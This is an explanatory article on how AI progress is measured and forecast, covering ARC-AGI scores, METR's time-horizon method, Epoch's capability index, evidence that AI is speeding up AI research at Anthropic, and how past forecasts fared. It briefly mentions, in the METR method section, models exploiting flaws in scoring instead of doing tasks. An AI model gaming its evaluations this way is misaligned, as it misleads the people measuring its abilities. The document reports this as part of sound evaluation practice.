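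In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when a game runs long. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, considers the adapted setup fair because OpenAI didn't develop those features for the test and offers them to all its customers. The features raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, more than the 32.5-point gap between it and Claude Opus 5 in the standard setup. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% therefore reflects a change of setup as well as a change of model.

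The logistic curve doesn't explain the whole jump. Converting the standard scores to odds should remove the flattening at both ends of the curve, though it is only a rough guide because the test rewards efficiency as well as success. The odds still rose unevenly. They barely moved in the spring, rose 86-fold by the time of Claude Opus 5, roughly quadrupled by September and then rose 1.4-fold by November. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in ability.

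The score may have risen from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months partly because of how models play. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more moves than people even when they succeeded. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A game's score can therefore go from almost nothing to almost full marks when a model grasps the rules, and if the games are about equally hard for a model, many of the scores will jump at around the same time. Taking the six-month rise as the normal pace of AI would be the same kind of mistake as taking a plateau for the normal pace.

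### The case for judging by releases

People who judge AI by its releases have some good reasons. A customer has to decide whether to pay for a particular model at its current price and with its current faults, and a trend line doesn't help much with that. When the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor and his team ran one standard test, running it on GPT-5 cost $30, while running it on the more accurate Claude Opus 4.1 cost $400. Those costs matter to a buyer, but a time horizon doesn't show them. Judging by releases can also favour a new model. Wildeford thought GPT-5 was a modest step in intelligence but the best version of ChatGPT yet for nearly all its users, about 98% of whom paid nothing, because it was faster, easier to use and less prone to making things up.

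A new version number also raises expectations. Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to the step from an iPhone 15 to an iPhone 16 (or, "to be charitable", from an iPhone 12). His main complaint was that AI's promoters change the standard after each launch. He argued that they had promised a transformation for two years, and when it didn't arrive, they asked everyone to be impressed that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4. Altman himself had compared the step to GPT-5 with the previous leap. METR's estimates suggest that he was roughly right about software tasks, but most users didn't experience the dramatic change he had led people to expect.

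Karpf also argued that the rapid growth people had extrapolated was the lower part of an S-curve. That is possible, but the early part of an S-curve is little guide to where the curve will level off, and one underwhelming launch adds hardly any evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cites this uncertainty as one reason not to fit a logistic curve to its data, which show no sign of slowing.

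Some releases do fall short. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people because it didn't advance the state of the art, though OpenAI hadn't built it to reason at length like o1. GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on a well-known programming test and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on the first two ARC-AGI tests. A release can also provide evidence against a forecast. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some observers thought that models of its kind might improve extremely quickly. Wildeford counted GPT-5 as strong evidence against that, since a much faster trend should have produced a much bigger leap by the following August.

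### Releases after GPT-5

In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, only 1.18 times its original estimate for GPT-5. METR called the result on-trend, although such a small increase could encourage anyone who believed in a plateau. The estimate's range, 75 to 350 minutes, was far too wide to detect a change of pace over three months.

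Comparisons over longer periods were evidence against the plateau claim. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. Commentators had announced a slowdown more than a year after this acceleration began. In May 2026, METR warned when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

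GPT-6 Astra followed in September, thirteen months after GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and the near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3. By then even prominent sceptics accepted that AI had advanced. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had treated GPT-5 as proof that building ever-larger models didn't work. While the new system was still in internal testing, he called it "amazing" in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. After the release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance.

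His remaining objections were about how far the results generalise. He accused Astra's admirers of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. He also expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize likewise declined to call the model generally intelligent, because the ARC games have fixed rules and clear goals. These are reasons to doubt some of the larger claims about GPT-6, but they don't support the claim that progress had stopped in 2025.

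The November update shows how much a ranking of releases can leave out. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra on its combined index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and TecStudio reported user complaints about the new model's faults. Second place and a five-point gain, which sound like a routine update, don't reflect how much costs fell. OpenAI had also cut the price of its top model by 20%, and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol now matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra came out.

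## What the AI trend lines measure and who disputes them

Charts of AI progress often show a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but some track what companies put into their models, such as money and computing power, and others track what the finished models can do. The inputs are easier to measure because nobody has to decide what counts as ability, but they are further from what most people want to know.

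### What goes into a model

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and spending is what those operations cost. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It improves when researchers find better ways to design and train models. Epoch AI estimated the growth of all three in studies published in 2024, using records that start between 2010 and 2016:

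| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip (Moore's law) | 1.4 times | 24 months |
| Spending on the largest training runs | 2.4 times | 9–10 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Training compute of leading models | 4–5 times | 5–6 months |

Training compute grew 16- to 25-fold every two years, the time Moore's law allows for one doubling. More than half of that growth, counted in doublings, came from higher spending, and the rest from more computation per dollar. Spending that grows 2.4-fold a year is 80 times higher after five years, so the compute trend depends on investors as much as on engineers. Chip makers faced the same problem as their factories became more expensive.

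Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the three, because researchers have to infer it from the changes in performance that compute and data don't explain. Epoch AI put the doubling time for efficiency between 5 and 14 months. Multiplying the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in what researchers call *effective compute*, very roughly 11 to 14 times a year. Ten times the effective compute does not make a model ten times as able, so ability has to be measured separately.

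### METR's time horizon, step by step

The best-known measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon. To find out how hard the tasks are for people, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.

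METR then gives each model the same tasks and the tools to work on them, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write out the formula, which amounts to

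odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are even, which is why h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. On a one-hour task the odds are 4 to 1, a success rate of 80%, so one hour is the model's 80% time horizon. Its 99% time horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% figures, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

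The last step is a straight line through the leading models:

log h = a + b × d

where d is the release date. The doubling time is ln 2 / b if the logarithm is natural. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the doubling time came out at about seven months for models released since 2019. The best models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take people under four minutes, and succeeded less than 10% of the time on those that take more than about four hours.

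Time horizons are easy to misread. A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When a model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. Its even chance of success applies to two-hour tasks overall, not to each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by an experienced employee.

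### From seven months to 3.6

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time, in days, depended on both the tasks and the period:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top row could hardly have changed much, because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the tasks do. Doubling every 196 days means growing 3.6-fold a year, while doubling every 89 days means growing 17-fold. The 89-day estimate is based on few models, and even the 131-day estimate has a range of 107 to 161 days.

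METR's next revision came on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented results from its newest evaluations. According to The Information's summary, which Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

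If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 110 days, it grows tenfold in a year. This doubling time is about half the original seven months, but it falls between January's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. Most of the drop therefore reflects a faster pace already visible in January, though the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

### How much the task times matter

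The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, but the timings for those tasks are the least reliable. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

Errors in the human task times affect the doubling time less than the time horizons themselves. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's time horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

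Errors that grow with task length can distort the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible source of such error, which is that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If so, the longest tasks would take an average professional longer than METR's figures imply, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different problem, which would remain even if METR had timed every task perfectly. He recalculated the time horizons for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of a task's length adds the same difficulty for AI. Tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes were hardly any harder as they got longer, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

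GPT-4 entered that easy stretch at 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed it by February 2025, with a time horizon of 60 minutes. If Fithian is right, some of the growth between those two models came easily. But growth did not slow once models reached the harder stretch, so his correction makes the later progress look more impressive.

Nearly all of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, so they also leave out much of what professionals do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes work calling for judgement that METR added for the November update. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above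 the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't use human times at all. Epoch AI collects scores from many benchmarks and estimates two things from them at once, how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the type of formula for a related index of mathematical ability:

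odds of success = e^(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Because benchmarks overlap, two models can be compared even if they have few tests in common. Epoch AI scales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Each additional ECI point multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor. A steady trend in the ECI is therefore a straight line on an ordinary chart, while a steady trend in the time horizon is straight only on a logarithmic one. The claim that "AI is improving exponentially" is hard to interpret because it depends on the unit chosen. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, in the way that one more degree Celsius is always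 the same amount of extra heat. A jump of five points, or a tenfold longer task, may be a large or a small improvement in ability.

Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on each of four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked the forecasts against later AI models. Three of the measures, the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, had accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines explained the data best, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

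The fourth measure, from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them for these conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers.

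### An S-curve with its midpoint in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani think the time horizon may be approaching a plateau. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and put the point of fastest growth at 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published in February 2026.

METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released that April, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. These estimates fall around the halfway point of the curve, so the ceiling should be roughly 200 minutes. METR had already estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, though with a range that included 200. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above 200 minutes. METR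 added Opus 4.6 to its chart two weeks after Ge and colleagues published.

Some of that increase comes from METR's revised tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to 310 minutes, still slightly below the low end of Opus 4.6's range. Later models scored much higher.

The S-curve had fitted the past data very well, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, because they chose their curve to minimise errors in the time horizon in minutes, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Measuring errors in minutes also gives early models very little weight. GPT-2's time horizon was a few seconds, so a curve could miss it by a factor of ten while adding almost nothing to the total error. The last few models therefore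 determined most of the curve's shape, and they are too few to give a reliable estimate of a ceiling.

Their second model has a more interesting idea behind it. It treats ability as a product:

h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning at length, "reasoning" is the quality of that reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. γ1 and γ2 are constants. Growth in the base was fastest in November 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving, and the fit put the fastest growth in reasoning at June 2026. On this account, reasoning sped up as the base slowed down, so the two together looked like a single exponential trend. The account also implies that the growth will end unless another breakthrough of the same size follows.

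This version stayed close to METR's long-run trend until about July 2026 and then fell below it. Extending the 196-day trend by the thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra gives 9 to 15 hours, depending on the starting estimate for GPT-5. Astra's actual figure is about a work week, far above both the S-curve and the exponential trend that Ge and colleagues thought might be too optimistic.

They could reply that another breakthrough has happened since, which their model would allow. They also said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their general warning that the same data points can fit very different futures is still sound, but their claim that the data already showed a slowdown is not.

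### Short time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

A more serious objection concerns what the trend implies for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on AI's performance on tasks inside their own companies. He converted each model's ECI score into a time horizon to get a trend estimate for that model. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google found on its own.

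Naam's reconstruction gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI available on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (an internal time horizon of about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Matching each company's data to its own models is fairer, and the ratios are still very large, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Naam lists three replies from critics: the ECI may not be the right measure to convert from, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible. He notes that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so the second reply is hard to test.

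Even a modest share of impossible tasks could produce much of Naam's gap. Suppose again that β is 1, so that the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, and that 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, perhaps because the request is unclear or the model lacks access to a file. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model then has to complete 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% time horizon across all tasks is a sixteenth of its 50% time horizon on possible tasks. If 19% are impossible, it is an eightieth. If more than 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% time horizon, however able it is. Even if impossible tasks explain much of the gap, an employer would still have to deal with them.

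OpenAI itself reports that its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America. METR had already given reasons to expect this gap. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and a factor of 33 is well within that range. Naam's numbers therefore count more against reading METR's chart as a forecast of office work than against METR's measurements.

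Time horizons on real work can also be much shorter than the chart's and still grow at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real-work time horizons also double every 3.6 months, they trail the chart by about a year and a half. At seven months per doubling, the lag is about three years. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies. This is weak evidence so far, since four months is just over one doubling at the current pace. If growth falls short of the trend by the same margin over another year, that will be a much better reason to doubt the extrapolations than the ratios are.

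### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Companies increasingly use AI to develop the next generation of AI, which could accelerate progress. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for evidence of this, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

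The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

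The doubled rate is more striking because progress was already fast in the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models arrived.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI added the rest. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

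Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so the redactions do not necessarily conceal a decisive case.

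They do affect how the public record looks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Readers without access to those models have to trust the scores reported by Anthropic and METR.

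Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. It defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings meet the definition of dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

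Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the effect is very recent or he was counting help that had not yet changed the trend.

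The two companies' findings could both be right, because each measured its own models on its own index. Google DeepMind's experience does show that the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to the pace of research. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, makes a similar point about the company's own figures. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

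*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) considers whether a speed-up would feed on itself. It divides the loop into three links: better models do more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. That effort also depends on compute for experiments, and some economists expect a shortage of compute to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. Davidson argues that Anthropic's results rule out the strong version of this view, because progress doubled without faster growth in compute. Compute could still become the limit later. He considers the evidence for self-sustaining acceleration real but not overwhelming, and thinks it "could go either way".

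### How far to extend the line

The time-horizon chart is good evidence about the next few points on the same chart. Forecasters who expected leading models to keep completing longer software tasks have been right since 2019, and when the trend changed, it got steeper. The evidence gets weaker quickly as the forecast gets longer. Starting from a 40-hour work week, the two doubling times give:

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 3 years |
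|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 130 hours | 1,400 hours |
| 3.6 months | 400 hours | 41,000 hours |

The two doubling times imply that in three years AI could complete tasks that take people about eight months or about twenty years of full-time work. METR's data support either doubling time, depending on the starting year, and nobody has timed people on tasks anywhere near that long. The trend in ability might slow without any technical obstacle if investors stopped increasing their spending at the recent rate, and a self-sustaining speed-up in research would make it steeper.

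A 40-hour point on METR's chart doesn't show that AI can replace an employee for a week. To conclude that, an employer would need to know how often AI succeeds at the employer's own work, including vague requests and tasks that only a person can judge. OpenAI's and Google's internal figures are an early attempt to measure this, and the task lengths at an 80% success rate are still in minutes.

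## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Past forecasts of AI progress help us judge how much to trust new ones. Since 2021, forecasters have often predicted what score AI would reach on a specific test by a specific date, so their predictions are easy to check. Older predictions were vaguer, and the famous ones were far too optimistic.

### Predictions that were too optimistic

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Machines in 1985 still fell far short of that. He and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

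Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton's forecast about reading scans could have come true without justifying his advice about the whole profession.

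In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. It had none in 2020 and started a small service in 2025.

People remember these predictions because they failed, so the predictions are poor evidence of how often optimists are wrong. Musk was also promoting his own company's cars. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that forecasters more generally tend to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they make the forecast. Simon's forecast of twenty years fits this pattern, though the finding comes from a small set of predictions.

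### Tests that AI passed early

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest with the forecasting company Hypermind. He asked *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events, how well AI would do by June 2022 on two tests. One was MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and the other was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares their answers with the results:

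| Test | Best score when the test came out | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They expected the odds of solving a problem to double, but they rose 13-fold. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH, though he believed he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. A year later, he published his own forecasts for July 2023, which were much more accurate. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th.

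The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. It put questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change to 169 superforecasters and specialists, and 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what AI went on to achieve:

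| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. If one event with a 10% chance happened, that would be little evidence of bad forecasting. Four look much worse, but all four depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

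Participants also greatly underestimated how much AI companies would spend. The superforecasters' median guess for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for 2023.

### The survey on 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to predict the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers from 421 people:

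| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code a model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert. The 1.13 result covers only five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested some of the strongest models on it, so the true figure may have been higher.

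Epoch AI judged the median forecasts mostly good, with Cybench as the exception. At the time, it put the OSWorld score at 66.3%, but it later raised that figure to 72.6%, which means the OSWorld forecast was also wrong, by nearly 13 points. With the revised figure, two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high.

The respondents were unusually optimistic about how fast AI would progress. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. This optimism doesn't seem to have distorted their forecasts, because respondents who expected such machines later were only slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

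Their other answers were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

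### Forecasts for 2026

Few forecasts for 2026 have a final result yet, but many have already turned out too low. The main collection of these forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute announced it in 2025 in *Introducing LEAP*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel that August, scored his own answers in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

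Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests. Most participants expected the time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looks about right.

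Almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that AI had found to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee it, and Gary Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

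Ajeya Cotra's forecast was the quickest to look wrong. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. At the usual pace of slightly under two doublings a year, the longest horizon would have reached a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her forecast in case the trend had sped up. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

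Cotra's revised forecast of 100 hours may turn out to be worse than her January one. METR's November results put the leading models at about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the result is 1.7 times her January forecast, and her revised forecast is 2.5 times the result. The comparison isn't final, because a month of the year remains and METR changed its tasks during the year. Still, her original range of 15 to 40 hours described 2026 reasonably well, even though it seemed badly wrong within weeks.

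### Revisions at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that publishes its forecasts and explains why they change. It became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of the year.

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median dates, which they thought were as likely to be too early as too late, were later. The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. In early 2026, several newspapers reported that the group had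 delayed its forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that these newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median.

The group did move its dates later, though by less than those reports implied. It now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. For that milestone, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave these medians:

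| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a discussion with another forecaster. Lifland: corrections to the group's model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; results from a new model |
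| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 |

Both had made much larger changes before. Kokotajlo's median went from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, when he discounted early dates because he thought the field attracted people who believed in them. He moved it to 2050 in 2022 after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

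The group also graded its scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), where Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Its prediction for OpenAI's revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion a year when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, but that graph contained an error. Time horizons were on schedule compared with a trajectory from the group's model at the time.

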